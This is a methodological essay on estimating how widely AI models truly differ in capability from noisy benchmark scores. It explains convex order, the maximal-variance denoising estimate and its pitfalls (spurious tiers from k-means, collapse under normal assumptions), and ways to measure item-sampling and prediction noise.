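# Estimating how widely AI models differ in capability from noisy benchmark scores: when the maximal-variance estimate is defensible

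## True scores, observed scores and convex order

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, usually by the share of correct answers. Scores on the same benchmark differ partly because some models are more capable than others and partly because of measurement error. A different set of similar questions, or a second run on the same questions, would have given somewhat different scores. Observed scores combine capability and error, so their spread doesn't directly show how far apart the models really are.

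We want to estimate how widely scores would vary across a stated group of models if there were no measurement error. We need this estimate to judge whether AI models are converging, or how many may pass some capability threshold.

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from the Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Arena uses these votes to calculate ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found fewer than 25 points between the top four models in March 2026, against roughly 97 in the previous year's edition. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap from the leader to the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

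These are gaps between ratings that contain error. Some of the top model's lead in a noisy table is usually luck, and if the table becomes less noisy, for example because more people vote, the gaps will tend to shrink even if no model has changed. Raman and colleagues tested whether noise could explain a related result, that developers improve most in the categories where they trail, and concluded that noise alone does not explain it. But they report the narrowing itself as raw differences between ratings.

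Counts have the same problem. Raman and colleagues also found that the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold over the period, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the share of frontier models that score within a chosen distance of a benchmark's ceiling. With that distance set at 0.05, three benchmarks in its data are saturated. A regulator might similarly count the models that exceed a given level of capability. In any such count, a model close to the threshold may fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

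### True score, observed score and noise

A model's *true score* is its average accuracy over repeated answers to every item in the population from which the benchmark samples its questions. Its *observed score* is its accuracy on one benchmark run. The *noise* is the observed score minus the true score. Nobody can observe a true score directly, but a longer test or more runs bring the observed score closer to it.

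This way of splitting a score is about a century old and comes from the testing of people, where it is called classical test theory. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly all current AI evaluations rely on it, mostly without acknowledgment, because reporting average accuracy as a model's capability treats each answer as an unbiased but noisy measurement. The true score concerns only accuracy on one population of questions and leaves open what general capability, if any, lies behind that accuracy.

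The goal is to estimate the spread of the true scores across the group, measured by their variance or standard deviation. The *variance* of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as accuracy.

The analyst has to name the group of models, because the spread depends on it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and remarks that the early ones are bad at everything and the late ones good at everything. The spread across all 39 therefore mostly reflects the passage of time. To judge how well a benchmark separates models at a given date, Krakauer uses the standard deviation among models released around that date. This quantity is better defined, but it is still calculated from observed scores,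 so noise would usually make it positive even if all those models had the same true score.

In a simple example, half the models in a group have a true score of 0.6 and half have 0.8. For every model, noise is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. A quarter of the observed scores are then 0.5, half are 0.7 and a quarter are 0.9. The true and observed scores both have a mean of 0.7. Every true score lies 0.1 from the mean, so the true variance is 0.01 and the true standard deviation is 0.1. Half the observed scores lie 0.2 from the mean and half equal it, so their variance is 0.02 and their standard deviation is about 0.14.

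The squaring is what does it. A push of 0.1 away from the mean takes a model's squared distance from 0.01 to 0.04. An equal push toward the mean takes it from 0.01 to 0. The outward push adds 0.03, the inward push removes 0.01, and on average the noise leaves 0.01 extra, which is its own variance. In general, when the noise has no correlation with the true scores,

Var(observed) = Var(true) + Var(noise).

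Noise can also make the number of models that pass a threshold look too low or too high. At a threshold of 0.75, half the models in the example truly pass, but only a quarter of the observed scores do. At 0.85, no model truly passes, but a quarter of the observed scores do.

### Self-consistency

The example has a property that carries most of the weight in what follows. Among the models whose true score is 0.6, the observed scores are 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.6. Among those at 0.8 they are 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.8. *Self-consistency* is the condition that this holds at every true score. With X for the true score and Y for the observed score,

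E[Y | X = x] = x for every x,

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among models with".

Self-consistency allows the size of the noise to differ between models. De Lara (2018), in *Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models*, points out that noise that depends on X still spreads out the distribution, provided it averages zero at each value of X. This matters for accuracy scores because their noise is never quite independent of the true score. A model with a true score of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02 from luck, while a model at 0.5 can gain much more.

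There is a decent argument for expecting self-consistency. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) treats an essay's true score as the average over a population of raters, and under the usual assumptions of test theory, the expected observed score then equals the true score. Similarly, if a model's true score is its average over all possible questions, and the benchmark's questions are a random sample of them, the model's expected score is its true score. However, all the models answer the same sample, so an unusually easy batch of questions raises the whole group's scores together. The averages are therefore correct over many possible batches but only approximately correct on any single one. Some errors also don't come from sampling, such as a wrong answer key or a test with too low a ceiling, and these can bring scores closer together instead of spreading them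 out.

Self-consistency is also a stronger assumption than evaluators usually make. Jo and Wilson formally assume that the noise averages zero overall and has zero covariance with the true score (in their prose they require full independence, which would be more than enough for self-consistency). Suppose three models have true scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a quirk of the test adds 0.02 to both the lowest and the highest score and subtracts 0.04 from the middle one. The errors sum to zero and do not correlate with the true scores. The observed scores are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82, and their variance is larger than the true variance, about 0.0075 against 0.0067, so by these measures the errors look like ordinary noise. But the lowest true score is below all three observed scores, so no average of the observed scores can equal 0.6. Jo and Wilson think that current AI systems systematically violate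 even the weaker assumption, because a model's performance shifts with the phrasing of a question or the settings of a run.

### Convex order, defined in three ways

The three-model example shows that comparing variances can miss differences between distributions. Convex order is a stricter comparison that uses the whole distribution. It has three equivalent definitions, each useful for a different purpose.

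A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never falls below the graph. The square is convex, and so is the distance from a fixed value. A distribution X lies below a distribution Y in convex order if the average of every convex function is no larger under X than under Y. In the example, the average square is 0.50 for the true scores and 0.51 for the observed scores. As De Lara explains, if X lies below Y, the two means are equal and the variance of X is no larger than that of Y. The converse fails because many pairs of distributions have no order, including any two different distributions with the same mean and variance. When X lies below Y, X is called a *mean-preserving contraction* of Y.

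**By a test at each threshold.** Nobody can try every convex function, but for scores on a single benchmark nobody has to. It is enough that the means are equal and that, for every number t,

E[(X − t)+] ≤ E[(Y − t)+].

The expression (X − t)+ is the amount by which X exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Its average is called the stop-loss transform, and insurers use it to price cover above a deductible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Capacity of MISO Optical Intensity Channels With Per-Antenna Intensity Constraints*, use it along with convex order to study signalling by light. For a benchmark, it is the average margin by which models clear a pass mark of t, counting those that fail as zero. The test suffices because any convex function on a line can be approximated as closely as one likes by adding hinges of the form (x − t)+ to a straight line.

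With a short list of scores the work is lighter still. Both sides of the inequality are made of straight segments in t, with corners only at scores that occur in one of the lists, so one need only check those values:

| t | True scores (0.6, 0.8) | Observed scores (0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9) | All models at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
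| 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0.6, half the true scores exceed t by 0.2, so the average excess across all true scores is 0.100. Two of the four observed scores exceed t by 0.1 and one by 0.3, for an average excess of 0.125. At t = 0.7 the two averages are equal, which the condition allows, since it requires only that the true scores never have the larger average excess. This holds at every t, so the true scores are a mean-preserving contraction of the observed scores. The three-model example fails the test at t = 0.62, where the average excess is 0.087 for the true scores and 0.080 for the observed scores.

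**By a self-consistent pairing.** The third definition rests on a theorem of Volker Strassen. *Bi-Martingale Optimal Transport and Its Applications* (Bołbotowski, 2025) gives the modern statement: X lies below Y in convex order exactly when the two distributions can be paired so that the Y-values attached to each X-value average to that X-value. Probabilists call such a pairing a martingale coupling, and its averaging condition is the same as self-consistency. In the example, the pairing attaches 0.5 and 0.7 to the true score 0.6, and 0.7 and 0.9 to the true score 0.8. Equal means do not guarantee that such a pairing exists. True scores of 0.4 and 1.0 also average 0.7, but no mixture of observed scores between 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.4.

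The theorem holds in both directions. If the errors on a benchmark are self-consistent, the true scores must lie below the observed scores in convex order, and an estimate can use this fact. Conversely, if the true scores lie below the observed scores in convex order, *some* self-consistent pairing of the two exists, but the actual pairing may be different. For example, the models at 0.6 could score 0.7 and 0.9 while the models at 0.8 score 0.5 and 0.7. The two lists of scores would be the same as before, and every line of the table would still hold. Convex order compares only the distributions, regardless of which model earned which score. It can therefore help estimate a group's spread or the share of the group above a line, but it cannot correct any one model's score.

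### What convex order leaves open

Even if we know that the true scores are a mean-preserving contraction of the observed scores, the models could still be identical. The last column of the table describes a group in which every model has a true score of 0.7. Its entries never exceed those for the observed scores, so this group's true scores are also a contraction of them. The pairing matches all four observed scores to 0.7, which would mean that the differences between them are due entirely to luck.

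Every variance between 0 and 0.02 is also possible. If each observed score moves toward 0.7 by the same fraction of its distance, the mean stays the same and the variance falls continuously from 0.02 to 0 as the fraction rises from 0 to 1. Each resulting list is a mean-preserving contraction of the original scores. No contraction has a variance above 0.02, because the square is a convex function. For these four observed scores, convex order therefore allows any true variance from 0 to 0.02 and gives no reason to prefer the actual value of 0.01 over the others.

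Neither a larger example nor a cleverer analysis of the same scores would remove this ambiguity. Suppose that a year later a new group of models takes a test of the same kind and the observed scores are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. True scores of 0.6 and 0.8 with noise of plus or minus 0.05 would produce exactly this list, and so would true scores of 0.65 and 0.75 with noise of plus or minus 0.1. In the first case, the models are as far apart as before and the test has become more precise. In the second, the test is as noisy as before and the standard deviation of the true scores has halved. An analyst who saw the observed variance fall from 0.02 to 0.0125 and concluded that the models had converged would be wrong in the first case and right in the second. Separate information about the size of the noise would distinguish the two cases, but without it the analyst needs a rule for choosing between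 them.

Convex-order denoising, a method from optimal transport that dates from February 2025, estimates the distribution of true scores. The analyst first chooses an *admissible set*, the family of distributions to which the true scores are assumed to belong. The analyst then takes the member with the largest variance among those that are mean-preserving contractions of the observed scores. This choice attributes as little of the observed variance as possible to noise. The admissible set is essential because, if it contained every distribution, the method would return the observed scores unchanged.

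No published work appears to have applied this method to AI evaluations as of December 2026, so the case for using it there has to rest on the mathematics and on what evaluators have measured about their noise. The closest related work is *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which also draws on optimal transport. It bounds the error in a benchmark's measured gap between two models when the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions differs from the mix one cares about. The bound is the distance between the two mixes (roughly, how far one would have to shift questions along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other) times a constant for how sharply the gap between the models changes with difficulty. It does not involve the spread of true scores across a group of models.

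## Computing the maximal-variance estimate on one benchmark

The rule of taking the largest variance comes from the more familiar aim of finding the candidate closest to the data. Hiew, Lim and colleagues (2025) introduced convex-order denoising with this aim in *Data Denoising with Self Consistency, Variance Maximization, and the Kantorovich Dominance*. For each admissible distribution, they consider every self-consistent pairing with the observed scores and take the average squared distance between the two members of a pair. The estimate is the distribution for which this average is smallest.

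### From the closest candidate to the most spread-out one

Write X for a candidate's true score and Y for the observed score that goes with it. The average squared distance expands to

E[(X − Y)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[XY] + E[X²].

Self-consistency determines the middle term. Among models with a true score of x, the observed scores average x, so the product XY averages x². Averaging over all values of x gives E[XY] = E[X²], and the expression shrinks to

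E[(X − Y)²] = E[Y²] − E[X²].

Self-consistency also makes the two means equal. Subtracting the same squared mean from both terms turns them into variances:

E[(X − Y)²] = Var(observed) − Var(candidate).

The data fix the observed variance. The distance is therefore smallest when the candidate's variance is largest.

We can check this on the four observed scores from the earlier example, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, whose variance is 0.02. If the true scores are 0.6 for the lower two models and 0.8 for the upper two, their variance is 0.01. Every observed score is then 0.1 from its true score, so the average squared distance is 0.01, which is 0.02 minus 0.01. If every model has a true score of 0.7, the variance of the true scores is 0. The distances are then 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, and their squares average 0.02, which is 0.02 minus 0.

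The right-hand side does not depend on the pairing, so all self-consistent pairings of a candidate with the data give the same average squared distance. An analyst therefore doesn't need to match each observed score to its true score. It is enough to check convex order, which establishes that some self-consistent pairing exists, and then compare variances.

The average squared distance is also the noise variance that the candidate implies, so the method attributes as little variance as possible to noise. The algebra gives no reason to think small noise is more likely than large noise.

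### When a largest variance exists

Some admissible sets have no member with the largest variance. Hiew and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the admissible set is closed and at least one of its members is a mean-preserving contraction of the observed scores. A set is closed if it contains every distribution that a sequence of its members converges to. Convergence here means that the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero. This distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired values, taken over all pairings, self-consistent or not, of the two distributions.

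The set of all distributions with a variance below 0.01 is not closed. On the four scores, an analyst could always find a candidate with a larger variance, such as 0.0099, then 0.00999. Changing "below" to "at most" fixes this. The other condition fails if, for example, the analyst allows only distributions with a mean of 0.75, because every contraction of these scores has a mean of 0.7.

The proof uses compactness. The contractions of a given set of scores form a compact set, which roughly means that the set includes its edges and does not extend to infinity. Its overlap with a closed admissible set is also compact. The variance is continuous, and a continuous quantity always reaches its maximum on a compact set. The theorem does not establish whether there is only one solution.

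### With no restriction, the scores come back unchanged

If every distribution is admissible, the observed distribution is the only solution. It is a contraction of itself, because each score can be paired with itself, and no contraction has a larger variance. Any contraction with the same variance is at an average squared distance of zero from the data, so it is identical to the data. Tarpey and Flury (1996), in *Self-Consistency*, prove the general result that a self-consistent summary of a one-dimensional quantity has a smaller variance than the quantity unless the two are the same.

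The Arena rates models from visitors' votes. In March 2025, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site, as part of the work for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The true gap was zero, but with an unrestricted admissible set, the maximal-variance estimate for these two entries would keep all 17 points.

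If the admissible set includes the observed distribution, the maximal-variance estimate is that distribution, with no noise removed. For instance, requiring true scores to lie between 0 and 1 changes nothing, because observed accuracies already lie in that range. On a single benchmark, the estimate removes noise only when the admissible set excludes the observed distribution, so the choice of that set needs at least as much scrutiny as the convex-order condition.

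### At most k distinct values

One possible restriction is that the group consists of a few kinds of model, and all models of one kind have the same true score. The admissible set then contains every distribution with at most k distinct values. Hiew and colleagues show that the estimate for this set is the solution to *k-means clustering*, a standard method that divides data into k groups to minimize the average squared distance from each data point to its group's mean.

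The best k-means solution is self-consistent, even though k-means does not require it. Suppose we assign each observed score to one of k points, in any way we like, and then move each point to the average of its assigned scores. The move cannot increase the average squared distance between the scores and their points, because the mean of a list is the value with the smallest average squared distance to it. There are still at most k points, so the new candidate is admissible. It is also self-consistent, because each point is now the average of the observed scores assigned to it.

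The same argument works for any admissible set that contains the candidate after the move. In particular, it works if the analyst also fixes the *weights* (the share of models at each value), because moving the points does not change these shares.

Exact k-means is computationally hard in general for data in two or more dimensions. For scores on a single line it is easy. Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, note that the best groups on a line are non-overlapping intervals, so one can sort the scores and only consider where to cut. With four scores and two groups, there are three places for the cut:

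| Lower group | Upper group | Group means | Variance left within groups | Estimated true variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.767 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.633 and 0.9 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 |

The last two columns always add up to the observed variance of 0.02. The largest estimate is 0.0133, a third above the true variance of 0.01, and two different cuts produce it. One cut puts a quarter of the models at 0.5 and three quarters at 0.767, while the other puts three quarters at 0.633 and a quarter at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, three quarters of the models therefore pass under the first cut and one quarter under the second, when the true share is a half.

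Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties have much the same effect. If the top score were 0.89 instead of 0.9, the best cut would come after the lowest score, and three quarters of the models would pass. If it were 0.91, the best cut would come before the highest score, and one quarter would pass. The estimated variance would change little, from 0.0130 to 0.0144. An analyst who wants to count models above a line should look at the next-best solutions as well as the best one. Software may not report them. The algorithm that Grønlund and colleagues describe resolves ties by a fixed rule, which in the example with a top score of 0.9 would select the solution where three quarters pass.

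Trying every combination of cuts would be slow for longer lists and more groups, so the algorithm builds the answer from smaller problems. To find the best way to divide the first m scores into i groups, it tries every possible starting point for the last group. For each one, it adds that group's sum of squared deviations from its mean to the smallest total, already computed, for dividing the earlier scores into i − 1 groups, and it keeps the division with the smallest result. A refined version, implemented in the R package Ckmeans.1d.dp, takes time proportional to k times the number of scores once they are sorted. On one benchmark, this exact method is safer than the more common Lloyd's algorithm, which improves an initial grouping step by step and can stop at one that isn't the best.

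### Fixing the weights

If the analyst knows that half the models have one true score and half have another, only the middle cut is possible. The estimated true scores are then 0.6 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.01, all of which are correct. When the weights are equal, the analyst can compute the estimate without a search by sorting the scores, dividing them into k groups of equal size and averaging each group.

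The estimate can still be too large when the analyst has the right number of values and the right weights. For the second year's scores in the earlier example, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, two values of equal weight again give 0.6 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. But the true scores could also be 0.65 and 0.75, with noise of plus or minus 0.1. Their variance is 0.0025, so the estimate would be four times too large.

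Sorting the models by their noisy scores causes the error. When the noise is large, it can raise a model from the weaker half to 0.75 and lower one from the stronger half to 0.65. Cutting the sorted list in the middle then puts both models in the wrong half, which pushes the two averages apart. The estimate is exact only if noise never makes a weaker model outscore a stronger one. When that holds, the gap between the groups is often visible without any method.

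The admissible set matters even more than these cases suggest, because the same four scores can give almost any answer:

| Admissible set | Estimated true scores | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| One value | all at 0.7 | 0 |
| Two values, half the models at each | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.0100 |
| At most two values | 0.5 and 0.767, or 0.633 and 0.9 | 0.0133 |
| At most three values | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, as observed | 0.0200 |

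Convex order alone allowed any variance from 0 to 0.02. Choosing k moves the estimate from one end of that range to the other.

### Tiers made of noise

The k-value set can produce groups where none exist, which is a worse problem than picking the wrong cut. Suppose that a very large number of models all have the same true score and that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is then zero, and the observed scores differ only because of noise.

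For k = 2, the best cut is in the middle. The upper half of the curve averages √(2/π), or about 0.798, and the lower half averages the negative of that. The estimated variance is therefore 2/π, or about 0.637. Larger values of k need numerical methods, and Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, computed them for an engineering problem, the conversion of a continuous signal into a limited number of levels with the least average squared error. This is k-means under another name. Subtracting Max's errors from 1 gives the estimated variances:

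| k | Average squared error | Estimated variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3634 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1902 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1175 | 0.883 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0799 | 0.920 | 0 |

If every model had a true accuracy of 0.7 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, an analyst using k = 2 would report one tier at about 0.676 and another at about 0.724, a spurious gap of nearly five percentage points.

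The method's assumptions all hold here. The noise averages zero at the only true score, and a single value counts as "at most two", so the true distribution is in the admissible set. The method doesn't select it because other distributions in the set have larger variances. Testing more models wouldn't help, since the figures already assume an unlimited number of them. Fixing the two weights at one half wouldn't help either, because the best cut is in the middle and already makes them equal.

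The method removes 36% of the variance with k = 2 and 8% with k = 5. These percentages apply whenever the observed scores follow a normal curve, however much of their variance is real. The method should remove the share that comes from noise, but k contains no information about that share.

*Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) notes that clustering methods can always produce partitions, so a statistical test can provide some protection against finding groups that aren't there. The paper discusses SigClust, which compares the data with a single normal distribution. The test simulates data from that distribution, splits the simulated data into two clusters and records the share of the variance that remains within them. If splitting the real scores leaves a clearly smaller share, a single normal distribution explains them poorly. For a large one-dimensional sample from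 a normal distribution, the share should be about 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, as *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) derives.

I don't expect this to settle much for a typical group of models. In the four-score example, the best cut leaves a third of the variance within groups. Four draws from one normal curve could easily produce the same result, even though these scores came from two distinct true scores. And scores that don't fit a normal curve may not come from exactly two true values.

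### Where could k come from?

A falling error as k increases is poor evidence for additional tiers, because the error also falls steadily when the scores are pure noise, as the table of Max's results illustrates. Max argues that once k is large, doubling it should cut the error to about a quarter. Increasing k until the fit stops improving is therefore an unreliable way to choose it, even though one run of Grønlund and colleagues' algorithm gives the best error for every number of groups up to the chosen maximum. Grønlund and colleagues also treat a version that fixes a penalty for each group instead of fixing k, but the analyst then has to justify the penalty.

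Evaluators often report that models fall into tiers, but this is a weak reason for setting k to the number of tiers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and compared each pair with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. It found a handful of statistically distinguishable tiers, where a naive reading of the scores would rank the models from 1 to 15. Grouping models this way is sensible when reading a leaderboard. However, two models share a tier when McNemar's test can't separate them, which may only mean that the benchmark had too few questions. Their true scores may still differ, and more questions might reveal the difference.

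The number of tiers also depends on how much confidence the analyst requires. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) computed a range of plausible ranks for each model and used the overlaps to form tiers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, raising the confidence level from 80% to 99% reduced the number of tiers from 15 to 8 and expanded the top tier from 13 models to 29. On the airline part of the Tau2 benchmark, raising it from 80% to 90% merged two tiers into one.

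These counts would also be poor values of k because they would leave the estimate almost the same as the raw scores. If the observed scores were roughly normal, then by Max's figures k = 8 would remove about 3.5% of the variance and k = 15 about 1.1%. Demanding more confidence would lower k, but would remove only slightly more.

### Normal distributions

An analyst who doesn't believe in tiers might make the common assumption that true scores follow a normal curve with an unknown mean and variance, which describes a smooth range of capability. With this admissible set, the estimate errs in one direction when the data are unlimited and in the opposite direction when they are finite.

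Suppose first that there are unlimited models, that scores lie on an unbounded scale, and that independent normal noise is added to normally distributed true scores. The observed scores are then also normal, and their variance is the true variance plus the noise variance. The observed distribution is therefore in the admissible set, and the maximal-variance estimate is the observed distribution itself, which still includes the noise.

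Hiew and colleagues study a related problem with several measurements of each item, and find the same sum of true and noise variance using Kantorovich dominance, a weaker relation than convex order. They then subtract the noise variance, which they estimate from directions in the data where the true signal doesn't vary. A single benchmark has only one direction, and the true signal varies along it, so the noise can't be estimated this way.

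The easiest way to check whether a candidate normal curve is a contraction of a finite list of observed scores is to use a version of convex order based on sorted scores, which *Sampling of probability measures in the convex order by Wasserstein projection* (2017) states in terms of quantile functions. The candidate must have the same mean as the observed scores, and for every share q, the lowest share q of the candidate's true scores must have an average at least as high as the lowest share q of the observed scores. For example, the bottom tenth of the true scores cannot be worse on average than the bottom tenth of the observed scores.

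Every normal distribution fails this test unless its variance is zero, which would put every model at 0.7. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05 is much narrower than the four observed scores. But its lowest 0.001% averages about 0.48, and no part of the observed list averages less than 0.5. A fraction this small has no practical importance, but convex order requires the test to hold for every fraction. A smaller standard deviation only moves the failure further into the tail.

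Hiew and colleagues note this collapse and give it as a reason for introducing the weaker relation. Adding more models does not prevent it, because any finite set of scores has a lowest one. For accuracy, even unlimited models would not help, because accuracies lie between 0 and 1 and every normal curve with a positive variance extends beyond both limits. This admissible set therefore always leads to an estimated variance of zero on real accuracy scores.

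### Restricting the spread directly

The k-value and normal sets restrict the shape of the distribution but not its spread, so the method chooses the largest spread the data allow for that shape. An analyst could instead restrict the spread, for example by admitting every distribution with a variance of at most 0.01. The estimated variance would then be exactly 0.01 for the four scores and for any other scores with an observed variance of at least 0.01, because shrinking scores toward their mean can produce any smaller variance.

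The estimate would equal the limit. It wouldn't determine the shape of the distribution, because an equal split between 0.6 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.01, and so do the four original scores after each has moved about 29% of the way toward 0.7. Such a limit is useful only if it comes from separate evidence, such as a measurement of the noise. But that measurement already gives the variance, so maximising adds nothing.

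### What to write down before computing

Because these choices affect the answer so much, a user should record them before looking at the scores, starting with the group of models. Suppose someone adds an old, weak model with a score of 0.1 to the four scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and keeps the admissible set of at most two values. The best cut now separates the old model from the other four. The estimate places the old model at 0.1 and the others at 0.7, so all differences among those four are attributed to noise. Without the old model, the same method gave the four a variance of 0.0133.

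The user has to state the admissible set exactly, including k, whether the weights are free or fixed, and the values of any fixed weights. "A few tiers" is too vague. If k comes from a count of statistical tiers, the user should also record the confidence level.

The reason for choosing an admissible set has to come from outside the scores. One good reason would be knowing how many different models a list of entries contains. The researchers who submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice knew this, so they could justify k = 1 for their two entries, and the estimate would correctly be a single rating of 1060.5. But people who know this usually also know which entries are copies of which model. They can average the copies directly, without the risk that sorting by score puts two copies of the same model in different groups.

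## Measuring the noise in benchmark scores

An analyst can use question-by-question results, but not final scores alone, to estimate how much of the variance in the scores is noise. These results form a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. The average of a row is that model's observed score, and the pattern of answers shows how far this average would probably move with other questions or another run. Estimating the noise this way doesn't require assuming tiers or a normal curve.

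### Item-sampling noise and prediction noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n questions of a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited population of similar questions. A model's observed score can then differ from its true score because the draw contains questions that are unusually easy or hard for that model, which is *item-sampling noise*. The score can also differ because the model answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which is *prediction noise*.

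Write x for the probability that a model answers a given question correctly. The law of total variance, a standard identity, splits the variance of one answer to a randomly drawn question into the variance of x between questions and the average variance of the answers to the same question. A score averages n independent questions, which makes its variance n times smaller:

Var(noise) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n.

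Here Var(x)/n is the item-sampling noise and E[x(1 − x)]/n is the prediction noise.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces both item-sampling noise and prediction noise, but repeating runs reduces only prediction noise. If a model answers every question K times and the analyst averages the scores, the variance from prediction noise falls by a factor of K. Suppose x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Miller calculates that total variance then falls by a third with two answers per question, by half with four and by five ninths with six. It can't fall by more than two thirds, because the item-sampling variance remains.

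If the models can answer without first writing out their reasoning, the analyst can remove the prediction noise by recording the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of sampling an answer. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is a poor substitute. At temperature zero, a model always gets right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. Its answers stop varying, but its chance of answering correctly now varies more between questions. In Miller's example, Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item-sampling noise at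 0.2, and the total was similar.

Prediction noise can be measured by running the benchmark several times, taking the variance of the answers to each question, averaging it over the questions and dividing by n, the number of questions. This is much better than taking the variance of the overall scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

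Estimates of item-sampling noise also need a correction. An average of five answers still contains some prediction noise, which looks like a difference in difficulty unless the analyst subtracts it. When Wang skipped this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, estimates of the item-sampling noise in the gap between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

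Each repeat also has to be a newly generated response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes collecting repeated judgments through a service that returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time. Run-to-run noise therefore appeared to be zero until Anand checked the response identifiers.

### When the questions are fixed

Item-sampling noise matters only if a claim extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions used, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US standards agency NIST, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

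Wang gives two cases where only the fixed set of questions matters: a driving test whose questions are public, and a list of important open problems. In these cases, the true score is the model's average over repeated answers to those questions. The only remaining noise is prediction noise, which the analyst can make as small as they like by running the model enough times.

Claims about how much models differ in capability usually concern the wider population, as does the definition of the true score used here. Error bars based only on reruns are too narrow for such claims. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard calculates intervals from reruns of the same tasks, and these published intervals separated 4 of the 16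 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### The binomial formula

When a model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the analyst can calculate the total noise without knowing how it splits. The two parts add up to E[x] − E[x]², and E[x] is the true score p, so

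Var(noise) = p(1 − p)/n.

This is the *binomial* noise variance, the same as for n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, show that the same total can split in different ways. The models that NIST describes averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". Their answers to the same question were more consistent on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies", but the penguin questions differed more from each other. On tests of equal length, a model that scores 83% has the same binomial noise on either task.

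Nobody knows p, and putting the observed score y in its place gives a slightly low figure, because the average of y(1 − y) over many possible tests is p(1 − p) times (n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this exactly. The estimate for a group of models is therefore the average of

y(1 − y)/(n − 1)

over the group. For the earlier scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, y(1 − y) averages 0.19. If they came from a test with 20 questions, the estimated noise variance would be 0.19/19, or 0.01, which is the noise variance that the example assumed. The correction is about 0.5% on 198 questions and 3.4% on 30. Wang leaves it out because it makes the estimate itself less stable.

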